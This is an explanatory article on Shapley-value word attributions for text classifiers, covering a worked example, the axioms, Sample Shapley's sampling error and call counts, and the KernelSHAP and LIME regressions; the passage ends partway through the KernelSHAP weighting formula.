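# Sample Shapley and related Shapley-value explanations for text models, and whether they are linear systems

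## What does a Shapley value say about a word in a text?

A Shapley-value explanation of a text model gives each word of the input a number. The numbers add up to the difference between the model's output for the full text and its output with all the words removed. Lloyd Shapley proposed the idea in cooperative game theory in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of joint work among the people who took part. Machine-learning researchers borrowed it because the words of a text together produce one output, and a user wants to know how much of it to attribute to each word. Computing the exact numbers is impractical for all but short texts, so people estimate them by averaging over random orders of the words or by fitting a regression. Two estimates for the same text can disagree about which words matter most. Whether linear algebra can explain that disagreement depends on exactly which quantity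 the methods estimate.

### One output, many words

A text classifier takes a text and returns a score for each of several labels. Given a restaurant review, a sentiment classifier might return a probability of 0.97 for "positive" and 0.03 for "negative". An explanation concerns one of these scores, usually the highest. *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification* (Yang, Yin and colleagues, 2023) treats the text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a score for its contribution to the predicted label. Computing the token scores requires only running the classifier on altered versions of the text and recording the outputs.

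Feeding the classifier one word at a time misses how a word affects the meaning of the words around it. *L-Shapley and C-Shapley* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a film review that reads "It is not heartwarming or entertaining. It just sucks." The paper's classifier labelled the review negative, and "not" clearly contributed a lot to that label. But "not" carries little or no sentiment by itself, so it would score about zero if the classifier saw it alone.

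Another shortcut is to remove one word at a time from the full text. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) illustrates the problem with the expression "1 OR 1". Hiding either 1 alone leaves the answer at 1, so both values seem irrelevant. Something similar can happen in a review that contains both "superb" and "excellent". Either word may be enough for a confident "positive", in which case deleting just one changes almost nothing and both score near zero.

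Each shortcut measures a word's effect in a single context, either an empty text or the full one. The Shapley value uses those two contexts and every one in between. Let the text have $n$ words and let $N$ be the set of all of them. A *coalition* $S$ is the subset of words left in the text when the others are removed. The *value function* $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the words in $S$ are present. Experimenters usually replace removed words with a padding or mask token, and this choice affects the scores. The *marginal contribution* of word $i$ to a coalition $S$ that lacks it is the change in output when the word is added, $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$.

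Now start from the empty text and put the words back one by one, in some order, until the text is complete. Each word makes one marginal contribution along the way, and its size depends on which words arrived earlier. The Shapley value of word $i$, written $\phi_i$, is the average of its marginal contributions over all $n!$ orders:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{O} \left[ v(P_i^O \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^O) \right]$$

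Here $O$ runs over the orders of arrival, and $P_i^O$ is the set of words that arrive before $i$ in order $O$. Whatever the order of arrival, every word goes back to its own place in the sentence. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, similarly described the value as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

### "Not very good", worked in full

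As an example, a model scores the phrase "not very good", where positive outputs mean favourable text and negative outputs mean unfavourable text. The three words form eight coalitions. In the invented outputs below, "good" is favourable, "very" strengthens it, and "not" reverses it, as one would expect.

| Words present | Output $v$ |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| not | −1 |
| very | 0 |
| good | 4 |
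| not, very | −1 |
| not, good | −3 |
| very, good | 5 |
| not, very, good | −2 |

The words can arrive in six orders. If "good" comes first, the output goes from 0 to 4, a contribution of 4. If "not" comes next, the output drops from 4 to −3, a contribution of −7. "Very" then softens the verdict from −3 to −2 and contributes 1. The same bookkeeping for every order gives this:

| Order of arrival | not | very | good | Sum |
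|---|---|---|---|---|
| not, very, good | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| not, good, very | −1 | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| very, not, good | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| very, good, not | −7 | 0 | 5 | −2 |
| good, not, very | −7 | 1 | 4 | −2 |
| good, very, not | −7 | 1 | 4 | −2 |
| **Average** | **−4** | **0.5** | **1.5** | **−2** |

So the Shapley value is −4 for "not", 0.5 for "very" and 1.5 for "good". Each row adds up to −2, the output for all the words minus the output for none, because the intermediate outputs cancel. The averages therefore add up to −2 too.

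Several rows repeat the same calculation. "Good" contributes −1 in two of them, since the coalition in front of it is {not, very} both times and it makes no difference which of those two words came first. Collecting such repeats gives the other standard formula, a sum over subsets:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} p_s \left[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \right], \qquad p_s = \frac{s!\,(n-1-s)!}{n!}$$

The sum runs over the coalitions that lack word $i$, and $s$ is the number of words in $S$. The weight $p_s$ is the share of orders in which exactly the words of $S$ come before $i$: they can arrive in $s!$ different orders, and the words after $i$ in $(n-1-s)!$. With three words the weight is 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each coalition of one word and 1/3 for the coalition of two. For "not" that gives

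$$\phi_{\text{not}} = \tfrac{1}{3}(-1) + \tfrac{1}{6}(-1) + \tfrac{1}{6}(-7) + \tfrac{1}{3}(-7) = -4,$$

the same as before. The weights depend on the number of words and on nothing else. A change of model changes the outputs that go into the formula and leaves the weights alone, so every Shapley value is a fixed linear combination of the $2^n$ outputs, however nonlinear the model may be.

Here is how the result compares with the two shortcuts.

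| Word | Alone | Deleted from the full phrase | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| not | −1 | −7 | −4 |
| very | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| good | 4 | −1 | 1.5 |
| **Sum** | **3** | **−7** | **−2** |

Neither shortcut gives scores that add up to the output of −2. Deletion gives "good" a negative score because the model outputs −1 for "not very" and −2 for "not very good". This score correctly describes the effect of removing "good" from this phrase, so deletion is the right tool for a user who wants to know exactly that. It requires only $n + 1$ model outputs. The Shapley value measures the word's average effect as the text fills up, which can differ in sign from the effect of deleting the word.

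The gap can widen as texts get longer. Chen and colleagues write the subset formula as an average within each coalition size followed by an average over the sizes, which shows that all sizes count equally. Only one coalition of size $n-1$ lacks a given word, so the effect of deleting that word from the complete text has weight $1/n$. That weight is a third in the three-word phrase but half a percent in a 200-word review, where nearly all the remaining weight falls on texts with several words missing.

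### Four axioms and one solution

Other ways of weighting the coalitions could also give plausible numbers. The usual defence of this average is axiomatic: it is the only division that satisfies a set of properties a fair division should have. *The Shapley value*, a textbook chapter by Maschler, Solan and Zamir, gives the four properties in their modern form.

- *Efficiency.* The scores add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$, the output for the full text minus the output for the empty one.
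- *Symmetry.* Two words that make the same marginal contribution to every coalition containing neither of them get the same score.
- *Null player.* A word that never changes the output, whatever else is present, gets zero.
- *Additivity.* If one value function is the sum of two others, each word's score is the sum of its scores under those two.

Shapley's 1953 paper had three axioms. According to Sobolev's entry *Shapley value* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, its efficiency axiom already covered players who contribute nothing. Game theorists also assume that the empty coalition is worth zero. But a classifier returns some probability even for a text of only padding, so $v(\emptyset)$ must be subtracted from the total here.

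The proof that only one solution satisfies these properties is short, and the example helps in following it. Any value function with $v(\emptyset) = 0$ is a sum of pieces, one for each non-empty coalition $T$. The piece for $T$ adds a fixed amount when all the words of $T$ are present and nothing otherwise. Štrumbelj and Kononenko call these amounts interactions and compute them from the smallest coalitions up, subtracting the interactions of all smaller subsets of $T$ from $v(T)$. "Not very good" has four non-zero interactions: −1 for "not", 4 for "good", 1 for "very" with "good", and −6 for "not" with "good". The −6 is the reversal, since "not" and "good" would add up to 3 without it, but the output for the pair is −3.

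Within a single piece, the axioms determine every word's score. Words outside $T$ are null players and get zero. Since the words in $T$ are interchangeable, symmetry gives them equal scores, and efficiency fixes their sum. By additivity, a word's score for the whole text is the sum of its scores from the pieces. "Not" gets −1 plus half of −6, which is −4. "Very" gets half of 1, which is 0.5. "Good" gets 4 plus half of −6 plus half of 1, which is 1.5.

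One might object that the Shapley value attributes to "good" three of the six points lost in the reversal, when a linguist would say that "not" does the reversing and "good" merely undergoes it. The symmetry axiom ignores that distinction because the loss occurs only when both words are present. Štrumbelj and Kononenko defend the equal split on the ground that without either word there would be no interaction to share out. Their defence is reasonable, but the split is a convention about credit and doesn't show how the model handles negation.

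Efficiency is the easiest of the axioms to check on a real model. In *Shapley in Context*, Chen and Guo (2026) applied the formula to FinBERT, a neural classifier adapted to financial text. They defined the output as the probability of "positive" minus the probability of "negative", so it runs from −1 to 1. They compared a sentence reporting strong earnings for the quarter, which had an output of about 0.94, with a neutral sentence about a financial statement for the year, which had an output of about −0.04. They divided the sentences into short phrases and replaced each absent phrase with its neutral counterpart. "Strong" scored 0.95, "earnings" 0.05 and "for this quarter" −0.02. These scores add up to 0.98, the difference between the two outputs, as efficiency requires.

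Additivity has a practical use in classifiers. When a user wants to know why the model chose one label over another, the natural output to explain is the difference between the two labels' probabilities. Chen and Guo point out that each word's score for that difference is its score for the first label minus its score for the second, so computing it requires no further model outputs.

If a word never lowers the output compared with its neutral replacement, whatever the surrounding words are, its score cannot be negative. But a word with a positive score can still lower the output in some contexts. "Good" scores 1.5 even though it lowers the output in three of the six orders above.

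All of this assumes that someone has already chosen a value function $v$. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics behind such methods, say this choice is often the most consequential one in the procedure. Two analysts who fill the gaps left by removed words differently have different functions $v$. The axioms determine a unique set of Shapley values for each function, and the two sets may well differ.

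### The cost of exact values

The example needed eight model outputs. Each additional word doubles that number, because every existing coalition can be formed with or without the new word. A text of $n$ words therefore has $2^n$ coalitions. The number of orders grows even faster, but orders share coalitions, so a program that stores each output has to compute it only once. The same outputs are used to score every word, so scoring all the words takes no more model calls than scoring one.

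A 20-word text has $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, subsets of words. A 200-word text, the length of an ordinary review, has $2^{200}$, or about $1.6 \times 10^{60}$. Yang and colleagues needed 3.47 seconds on average to explain a restaurant review using 200 altered copies of the text, with a classifier built on the language model BERT and running on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. At that pace, running the classifier on every subset would take about five hours for a 20-word sentence and around $10^{51}$ years for a 200-word review.

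An algorithm that computes exact Shapley values for every model cannot skip any coalition, because each of the $2^n$ outputs has a nonzero weight in the subset formula. If two models agree on every coalition except one, their Shapley values differ, so a method that skips that coalition cannot be exact for both. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that the problem is NP-hard in general even when the value function has a compact description, so no known algorithm solves all cases in a time that grows only as a power of the number of words.

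Shapley values are easier to compute for some kinds of model. If a model adds up a separate amount for each word, a word's marginal contribution is the same in every coalition, and that amount is its Shapley value. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) lists fast exact methods for decision trees, linear models and a handful of other families, all of which use the model's internal structure. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) covers classifiers whose similarity function is a product with one factor per feature. On four collections of texts, with 5,000 features per model, its algorithm took between 0.21 and 0.68 seconds per text, and the typical error was below one ten-millionth. A BERT-style classifier does not break up into factors like that, and anyone who can see only its outputs has to estimate the Shapley values.

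### From dividing profits to explaining predictions

Shapley had economies in mind, and in his 1967 paper he worked out what a landlord and a group of landless peasants would each receive from a harvest, and how traders holding only left or only right gloves would share the money from complete pairs. For decades the value was used for problems like these. Its early uses in statistics and machine learning included measuring the importance of variables in linear regression, where the analyst refitted the model on every subset of the variables.

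Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied the Shapley value to explaining single predictions by any classifier. In earlier work they had retrained the classifier for each subset of features. In 2010 they kept the trained classifier, replaced the missing features with random values and averaged the outputs. Dissatisfied with masking one feature at a time, they had decided to divide interactions equally among the features involved, and they proved that this gives the Shapley value. On "1 OR 1", each input gets 1/8. The two scores add up to 1/4, the difference between the certain answer and the 3/4 chance of a 1 when both inputs are unknown. Exact computation takes exponential time, so they sampled feature orders at random instead. They tried the method on 23 data sets, none of them text. The largest had 279 features, about as many as a long review has words, and a single explanation for it could take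 more than an hour on a laptop. They judged the method less suitable for models with several hundred features.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) made the approach widely known under the name SHAP, for Shapley additive explanations. Lundberg and Lee observed that six existing methods, including LIME, all explain a prediction as a constant plus one number for each feature that is present. They showed that, among explanations of this form, Shapley values are the only scores with three properties. Local accuracy requires the sum to match the model's output on the full input, and missingness requires a feature absent from the input to get a score of zero. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every context, the feature's score does not go down. Consistency leads to the same values as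 additivity, and many readers will find it easier to accept.

As a formula of this kind, the explanation of "not very good" is 0 − 4 + 0.5 + 1.5, and a term drops out when its word is missing. The formula matches the model's output for the full phrase and for the empty one. For "very good" it gives 2, where the model's output was 5, and for "good" alone it gives 1.5 instead of 4. Three scores cannot reproduce the model's outputs for all eight subsets of the words, and the Shapley values are one compromise among them. Lundberg and Lee showed that this compromise solves a weighted least-squares regression, which gave practitioners a second way to estimate the scores, besides the random orders that Štrumbelj and Kononenko had used.

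## How does Sample Shapley work, and how many model calls does it need?

The Shapley value averages a word's contributions over every order in which the words could arrive. Sample Shapley averages over a random sample of those orders instead, much as a pollster estimates the opinion of a country from a thousand interviews. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model on the text with all the words removed and record the output.
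2. Shuffle the words into a random order, with every order equally likely.
3. Put the first word of that order back in its place in the text, run the model again, and record the change in output as that word's contribution.
4. Do the same with the next word, and go on until the text is complete.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for $m$ orders and average each word's $m$ contributions.

Suppose three shuffles of "not very good" give the orders "good, not, very", then "not, good, very", then "very, good, not". "Not" contributes −7, −1 and −7, so its estimated score is −5. The estimates for "very" and "good" are 0.67 and 2.33. The exact scores are −4 for "not", 0.5 for "very" and 1.5 for "good". Three orders were enough to rank the words correctly in this example, but the estimate for "not" is off by 1.

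This kind of sampling predates its use on classifiers. Around 1960, Irwin Mann and Lloyd Shapley used random sampling to estimate the voting power of the members of the US electoral college, a game with 51 players. In *Values of Large Games, VI* (1962), they found a way to calculate the values exactly, and the results supported the earlier conclusion that the system favours the larger states. In *Polynomial calculation of the Shapley value based on sampling* (2009), Castro, Gómez and Tejada developed a sampling method that works for any cooperative game. Štrumbelj and Kononenko cited their algorithm a year later and adapted it to classifiers.

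The method has many names. Tang, Chen and Ji (2022), in *Identifying the Source of Vulnerability in Explanation Discrepancy*, call it Sample Shapley, Chen and colleagues write SampleShapley, and both credit Štrumbelj and Kononenko. Yang and colleagues, who also credit Castro's group, call it Shapley Value Sampling, as does Captum, a widely used explanation library. Game theorists often call it ApproShapley or permutation sampling, Google Cloud calls it Sampled Shapley, and *Shapley Values* (2025) uses PermutationSHAP. The SHAP package's documentation calls the 2010 version IME. All these names refer to averages over random orders, but the implementations differ in how they use each order.

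### Separate draws and shared orders

Štrumbelj and Kononenko's algorithm scores one feature at a time. To score the word "not" in a text, it draws $m$ random orders of the words. For each order, it calls the model twice, once on the words that precede "not" in that order and once on the same words plus "not". It draws new orders for every other word, so a text of $n$ words takes $2nm$ calls.

With each order, their algorithm also draws a random input and takes the values of the missing features from it. They defined $v(S)$ as the average output over all possible ways of filling in the missing features, and computing even one such average exactly could take exponentially many calls. Both calls of a pair use the same random input, so the two filled-in inputs differ only in the feature under study. This step is unnecessary when missing features are replaced with a fixed padding or mask token,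 as is usual for text.

The five steps above use each order for all the words. This roughly halves the number of model calls, because each output is used twice, as the value after adding one word and the value before adding the next. Each order takes $n$ calls, so $m$ orders take $nm + 1$, including one call for the empty text. Captum's code works this way. Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues note in *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation* (2013) that sharing an order among all the players leaves the error bound for each player unchanged.

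Sharing orders also makes the scores sum to exactly $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$ for any $m$, because the intermediate outputs cancel along every order, as they did in each row of the "not very good" table. With separate draws, the intermediate outputs may not cancel. For example, with one draw per word, "not" might contribute −1 because it came first in its order, while "very" contributes 1 and "good" contributes 4 in their own orders. The scores then add up to 4, when the right total is −2. With 100 draws per word, the total is still off by about 0.4 in a typical run.

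Sample Shapley satisfies efficiency exactly in every run only if it uses a fixed filler as well as shared orders. If each order takes its missing values from a different random input, the contributions from that order add up to the output for the text minus the output for that input, so the total varies with the inputs drawn.

A correct total is no evidence that the individual scores are accurate. A single order satisfies efficiency perfectly but gives "not" either −1 or −7, never −4. Because the errors sum to zero, a run that scores "not" too low must score some other word too high. This link is strong in a three-word phrase but weak on average in a long text. The average covariance between two words' contributions is $-1/(n - 1)$ times the average variance, or $-1/49$ times for 50 words.

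Separate draws have one advantage, which is that each word can have its own number of draws. Sankaran (2026), in a set of lecture notes titled *SHAP Computation*, describes programs that track how much each feature's contributions vary and give more draws to the features that vary most. A program that walks whole orders gives every word the same number. For a fixed error per word, the number of model calls is proportional to twice the sum of the variances with separate draws, and to $n$ times the largest variance with shared orders. Separate draws therefore need fewer calls if the average variance is less than half of the largest.

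That can easily happen when a few features have most of the effect on the output. On the heart-arrhythmia data set in Štrumbelj and Kononenko's experiments, which has 279 features, the largest variance for any feature was 0.03 and the average was about 0.001. By the formula above, separate draws would need about a fifteenth as many calls as shared orders. A long review in which five words carry the sentiment may be similar, though a program needs some draws to find those words. For "not very good", a standard error of 0.3 or less takes 390 calls with separate draws and about 300 with shared orders. From here on, "Sample Shapley" means the version with shared orders and a fixed filler unless otherwise noted.

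### Right on average, and wrong by how much

Sample Shapley is *unbiased*: its estimates are neither too high nor too low on average over many runs. To prove it, let $X_j$ be the marginal contribution of word $i$ in the $j$-th order. Each of the $n!$ orders has probability $1/n!$, so the expected value of $X_j$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[X_j] = \sum_{O} \frac{1}{n!} \left[ v(P_i^O \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^O) \right] = \phi_i,$$

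which is the definition of the Shapley value. The estimate $\hat\phi_i$ is the average of $X_1, \dots, X_m$, and the expected value of an average is the average of the expected values, so $\mathbb{E}[\hat\phi_i] = \phi_i$. The proof never uses the other words' scores, so it covers separate draws and shared orders alike. It also makes no assumption about the model. But the estimate is unbiased only for the value function that the analyst chose.

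How far a single run strays depends on the spread of the contributions. Let $\sigma_i^2$ be the variance of word $i$'s contribution across all orders. The orders are independent, so the variance of the sum $X_1 + \dots + X_m$ is $m\sigma_i^2$. Dividing the sum by $m$ divides its variance by $m^2$:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\phi_i) = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{m}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sqrt{m}}.$$

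The word "not" contributes −7 if "good" is already there and −1 if it isn't, with equal chance. Both outcomes are 3 away from the mean of −4, so the standard deviation is 3, and with 100 orders the standard error is 0.3. For example, if "good" precedes "not" in 58 of the 100 orders, the estimate is −4.48.

Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders, halving it takes four times as many orders. Cutting it from 0.3 to 0.03 takes 10,000 orders, even for a phrase with only eight coalitions. There is no reason to sample in that case, since eight model calls give the exact answer.

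Kolpaczki, Bengs and colleagues (2023) argue in *Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions* that researchers should compare methods by their number of model calls, because running the model takes most of the time. With $T$ calls, Sample Shapley can sample about $T/n$ orders, so the variance of each score is about $n\sigma_i^2/T$. If the spread of a word's contributions stayed the same, a text twice as long would need twice the calls for the same accuracy. This growth is far slower than in the exact calculation, where each additional word doubles the number of calls.

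### A guarantee for any model

The standard error depends on $\sigma_i$, which the analyst doesn't know in advance. The *range* of the contributions, the distance between the smallest and largest possible values, is much easier to find. A probability lies between 0 and 1, so adding a word can change it by −1 to 1, a range of 2. Given the range, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that the estimate is off by more than a chosen amount.

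Let $r$ be the range and $\varepsilon$ the largest error the analyst will accept. For any positive number $s$,

$$P(\hat\phi_i - \phi_i \ge \varepsilon) = P\left(e^{s\sum_j (X_j - \phi_i)} \ge e^{sm\varepsilon}\right) \le e^{-sm\varepsilon} \prod_{j=1}^{m} \mathbb{E}\left[e^{s(X_j - \phi_i)}\right].$$

The inequality here is Markov's: a quantity that is never negative reaches a level $a$ with a probability of at most its mean divided by $a$. Independence of the orders lets the mean of the product split into a product of means. Hoeffding showed that each of these means is at most $e^{s^2r^2/8}$ when the variable has range $r$. The right-hand side is therefore at most $e^{-sm\varepsilon + ms^2r^2/8}$, and choosing $s = 4\varepsilon/r^2$ makes that as small as possible. The same argument covers errors in the other direction, which doubles the bound:

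$$P(|\hat\phi_i - \phi_i| \ge \varepsilon) \le 2\exp\left(-\frac{2m\varepsilon^2}{r^2}\right).$$

Setting the right-hand side to the accepted risk of failure $\delta$ and solving for $m$ gives the number of orders that Maleki and colleagues recommend when the range is known:

$$m \ge \frac{r^2 \ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

An error below 0.05 with 95% confidence means $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.05$. With $r = 2$, the formula gives $4 \times 3.689 / 0.005$, or about 2,950 orders. A 50-word text then needs about 147,500 model calls, which would take about 43 minutes at the speed of Yang and colleagues' BERT classifier.

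The formula does not include the number of words, so a tweet and a long review need the same number of orders, though each order takes more calls for the review. For texts of up to 15 words, meeting the guarantee takes more calls than computing the Shapley values exactly. With 15 words, 2,950 orders take 44,250 calls, while the exact computation takes 32,768, one for each coalition.

The guarantee also applies to each word separately. At 95% confidence per word, an average of two or three estimates out of 50 could still be off by more than 0.05. Dividing the risk $\delta$ by 50 is enough to get all 50 within 0.05 at once with 95% confidence, but it raises the number needed to about 6,080 orders, or 304,000 calls.

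Castro's group based their error estimate on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent draws is approximately normal. Maleki and colleagues object that this holds only as the number of draws goes to infinity, and that nobody can say how large the error is for a finite number without knowing more about the contributions. Hoeffding's and Chebyshev's inequalities both hold for any finite number of draws. Chebyshev's gives $m \ge \sigma_i^2/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$, which can require fewer orders than Hoeffding's if the variance is known and small. If the analyst knows only the range, she must assume the largest possible variance, which is 1 here, and Chebyshev's formula then requires 8,000 orders. Saavedra-Nieves (2022), in *Sampling techniques for the approximation of solutions for TU games*, calculates that Hoeffding's requires fewer orders in that situation whenever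 the accepted risk is 23% or less.

### Why fewer orders are usually enough

A bound that holds for every possible model must cover the worst case, which is a word that changes the output from 0 to 1 in half of the orders and from 1 to 0 in the other half. This gives a variance of 1. Even for such a word, the normal approximation gives about 1,540 orders instead of 2,950, so a strict guarantee requires almost twice as many. The rest of the overestimate comes from assuming a variance of 1, since hardly any word in a real text behaves like that.

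The variance can be much smaller than in the worst case. Suppose the output rises from 0 to 1 as words are added back, without ever falling. In any order, the contributions are then positive or zero and add up to 1, so their squares add up to at most 1. The sum of the words' variances therefore cannot exceed 1, and in a 50-word text the average variance is at most 0.02. Under the normal approximation, a word with that variance needs about 31 orders for an error below 0.05 with 95% confidence. Chebyshev's inequality, which doesn't assume normality, gives 160. Negation and contrast break the assumption that the output never falls, but a text would need a great many such reversals to approach the worst case.

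Štrumbelj and Kononenko's measurements agree with this. They calculated that, in the worst case, keeping the error below 0.01 with 99% confidence takes about 65,000 samples per feature. They then drew 50,000 samples per feature on each of their 23 data sets to measure the actual variances. The highest variance for any single feature was 0.44, on a synthetic puzzle with four features. The sum of the variances over all the features of a data set ranged from 0.14 to 1.62 and did not tend to grow with the number of features. For the arrhythmia data, which has 279 features, the worst-case rule would require about 18 million samples in total, but the measured variances reduce that to about 18,000.

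They also found that the number of samples needed depends on the model. Classifiers that had learned almost nothing from the data needed few samples, because their output barely changed with the input. The hardest model to explain was a neural network trained to recognise inputs in which exactly two features had a certain value. None of their data sets contained text, so these variances are only a rough guide to language models.

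Since the variance is much smaller than the bound assumes and differs greatly between texts, it makes sense to estimate it during the run. After a first batch of orders, the program computes the sample standard deviation $s_i$ of each word's contributions and the estimated standard error $s_i/\sqrt{m}$. If 1.96 times the largest standard error is still above the accepted error, it draws another batch. Estimating the variance requires no additional model calls, because the program has already computed the contributions. Štrumbelj and Kononenko suggested estimating the variance during sampling but left it to later work.

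An absolute error of 0.05 may be the wrong target, though. If the scores of 50 words add up to 1, the average score is 0.02, and an error of 0.05 could put an ordinary word near the top of the ranking. The *general usage* guide for shapr, an R package, describes a relative rule in which estimation stops when the standard deviation of every score is below 0.02 times the gap between the highest and lowest scores. The package applies this rule to a regression-based estimator, but the rule works just as well for random orders. The scores for "not very good" span 5.5 points, so each standard error must fall below 0.11, which takes about 744 orders.

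The observed variance can mislead when a word rarely changes the output. Suppose a review has 20 words of praise, any one of which is enough to take the output from 0 to 1. Each word contributes 1 if it arrives before the other 19 and 0 otherwise, so its Shapley value is 0.05. In 25 random orders, a given word has a 28% chance of never arriving first. On average, five or six of the 20 words would end up with a score and an observed variance of exactly zero, and a program that checked only those words would stop sampling. Maleki and colleagues' objection to the normal approximation is a serious one in a case like this. A sensible program runs a minimum number of orders before it uses the observed variance to decide when to stop. A few hundred would be enough here, because after 200 orders the chance of missing a given word is below one in 10,000.

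### What "25 samples" means

Captum's *Shapley Value Sampling* page defines `n_samples` as the number of feature permutations tested, with a default of 25. Each permutation takes one model call per token, and the whole run takes one more, so the default takes 5,001 calls for a 200-token review. Captum's *Kernel SHAP* page uses `n_samples` for the number of altered inputs run through the model, with a default of 50. At the same `n_samples`, Shapley Value Sampling therefore takes about 200 times as many model calls as Kernel SHAP for this review, and the ratio grows in proportion to the text's length.

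Yang and colleagues timed Captum's implementations of both methods on the same restaurant reviews. With 25 samples, KernelSHAP took 1.92 seconds per review and Sample Shapley took 183.72. Even with 8,000 samples, KernelSHAP was faster, at 123.29 seconds. Comparing the methods at 25 samples each therefore gives Sample Shapley almost 100 times as much computing time.

Here are the conversions for three lengths of text, leaving out the single call on the empty text.

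| Words | All coalitions | 25 orders | 100 orders | 2,950 orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 250 | 1,000 | 29,500 |
| 50 | about $10^{15}$ | 1,250 | 5,000 | 147,500 |
| 200 | about $10^{60}$ | 5,000 | 20,000 | 590,000 |

The questions in TREC, one of the four data sets that Tang and colleagues used, average 10 words. Exact Shapley values for a 10-word question have no sampling error and take about as many model calls as sampling 100 orders, provided the program stores the model's outputs. Captum's own routine for exact values goes through every order without storing anything, which takes $n \times n!$ calls, and its documentation includes a warning against using it for seven features or more. For seven words it would make 35,280 calls, when 128 are enough with stored outputs.

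For long texts, 25 orders is a small sample. The standard error is still a fifth of the spread of a single contribution. In the 50-word text whose output only rises, that could be as much as 0.028 for an average word, which is more than the average score of 0.02. A run of this size should find a word that dominates the text but can't reliably rank the minor ones. In their comparison of methods on text, Chen and colleagues set an even lower limit of four model calls per word, enough for four shared orders or two separate draws per word.

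Running several altered texts through the model in one batch saves time but doesn't reduce the number of calls. Each order determines all its coalitions in advance, so a program can prepare the texts together and batch them, although Yang and colleagues describe the need to follow each order step by step as a bottleneck. Captum has a setting for batching but runs the texts one at a time by default. Reducing the number of calls requires either choosing orders better, such as by pairing each order with its reverse or balancing the positions at which each word is added, or using the outputs differently.

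## How do KernelSHAP and LIME get word scores from a regression?

In Sample Shapley, each model output along an order affects the scores of only two words. A regression can use the same output for every word in the text. KernelSHAP and LIME both follow this recipe:

1. Remove a random set of words from the text.
2. Run the model on what remains and record the output.
3. Repeat this a few hundred or a few thousand times.
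4. Fit a linear model that predicts the output from which words were present, with one coefficient per word.

The regression's coefficients are the word scores. Each altered text becomes a row $z$, with a one for each word still present and a zero for each word removed. For example, if the original phrase is "not very good", the altered text "not good" becomes (1, 0, 1). The rows form the design matrix $Z$, and the model's recorded outputs form the vector $y$.

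Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, call the least-squares problems in KernelSHAP and LIME very close. They list two differences, one of which applies only to tables of numbers. The other is how much weight each altered text gets in the fit, and this is enough to make the two methods' word scores differ.

### LIME fits a linear model near the text

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. They wanted a simple model that imitates the classifier on texts similar to the one under study, even if it fails elsewhere. LIME chooses the simple model $g$ that minimises

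$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\left[f(z) - g(z)\right]^2 + \Omega(g).$$

Here $f(z)$ is the classifier's output on the altered text, $\pi(z)$ is a weight that is larger for texts closer to the original, and $\Omega(g)$ penalizes the complexity of $g$. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues allowed at most $K$ words to have a score, so that users would see a short list. Finding the best $K$ words exactly is intractable, so they picked the words with the lasso, a regression that sets small coefficients to zero, and then refitted the coefficients of those words by least squares.

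In one example from the LIME paper, a classifier distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME's explanations showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, describe what the public code does. For a text with $d$ distinct words, the program picks a number of words to delete, with every number from 1 to $d$ equally likely, and then picks that many words at random. It deletes every occurrence of a chosen word, so a review that uses "good" ten times has a single coefficient for it. A text with $s$ deleted words gets the weight

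$$\pi = \exp\left(-\frac{\left(1 - \sqrt{1 - s/d}\right)^2}{2\nu^2}\right),$$

which comes from the cosine distance between its row and a row of ones. The *bandwidth* $\nu$ sets how fast the weight falls, and its default is 0.25. A text that has lost a tenth of its words then has a weight of 0.98, one that has lost half has 0.50, and one that has lost nine tenths has 0.02.

The program draws 5,000 texts by default and fits an intercept along with the word coefficients. It uses ridge regression, which adds $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared coefficients to the loss. With the default $\lambda = 1$ and a few dozen distinct words, this penalty hardly matters, and Mardaoui and Garreau leave it out of their analysis. The solution is then

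$$\hat\beta = (Z^\top W Z)^{-1} Z^\top W y,$$

where $W$ has the weights on its diagonal and $Z$ has an extra column of ones for the intercept.

Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth, and the choice can change the sign of a word's score. In one of their experiments, the word "came" had a negative coefficient at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2.

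### The regression whose solution is the Shapley value

With the right weights and a constraint, the same kind of regression gives exact Shapley values. The scores $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_n$ are the numbers that minimise

$$\sum_{0 < |S| < n} w(|S|)\left[v(S) - v(\emptyset) - \sum_{j \in S}\phi_j\right]^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{j=1}^n \phi_j = v(N) - v(\emptyset),$$

where a coalition of $s$ words has the weight

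$$w(s) = \frac{1}{\binom{n}{s}\,s\,(n-s)}.$$

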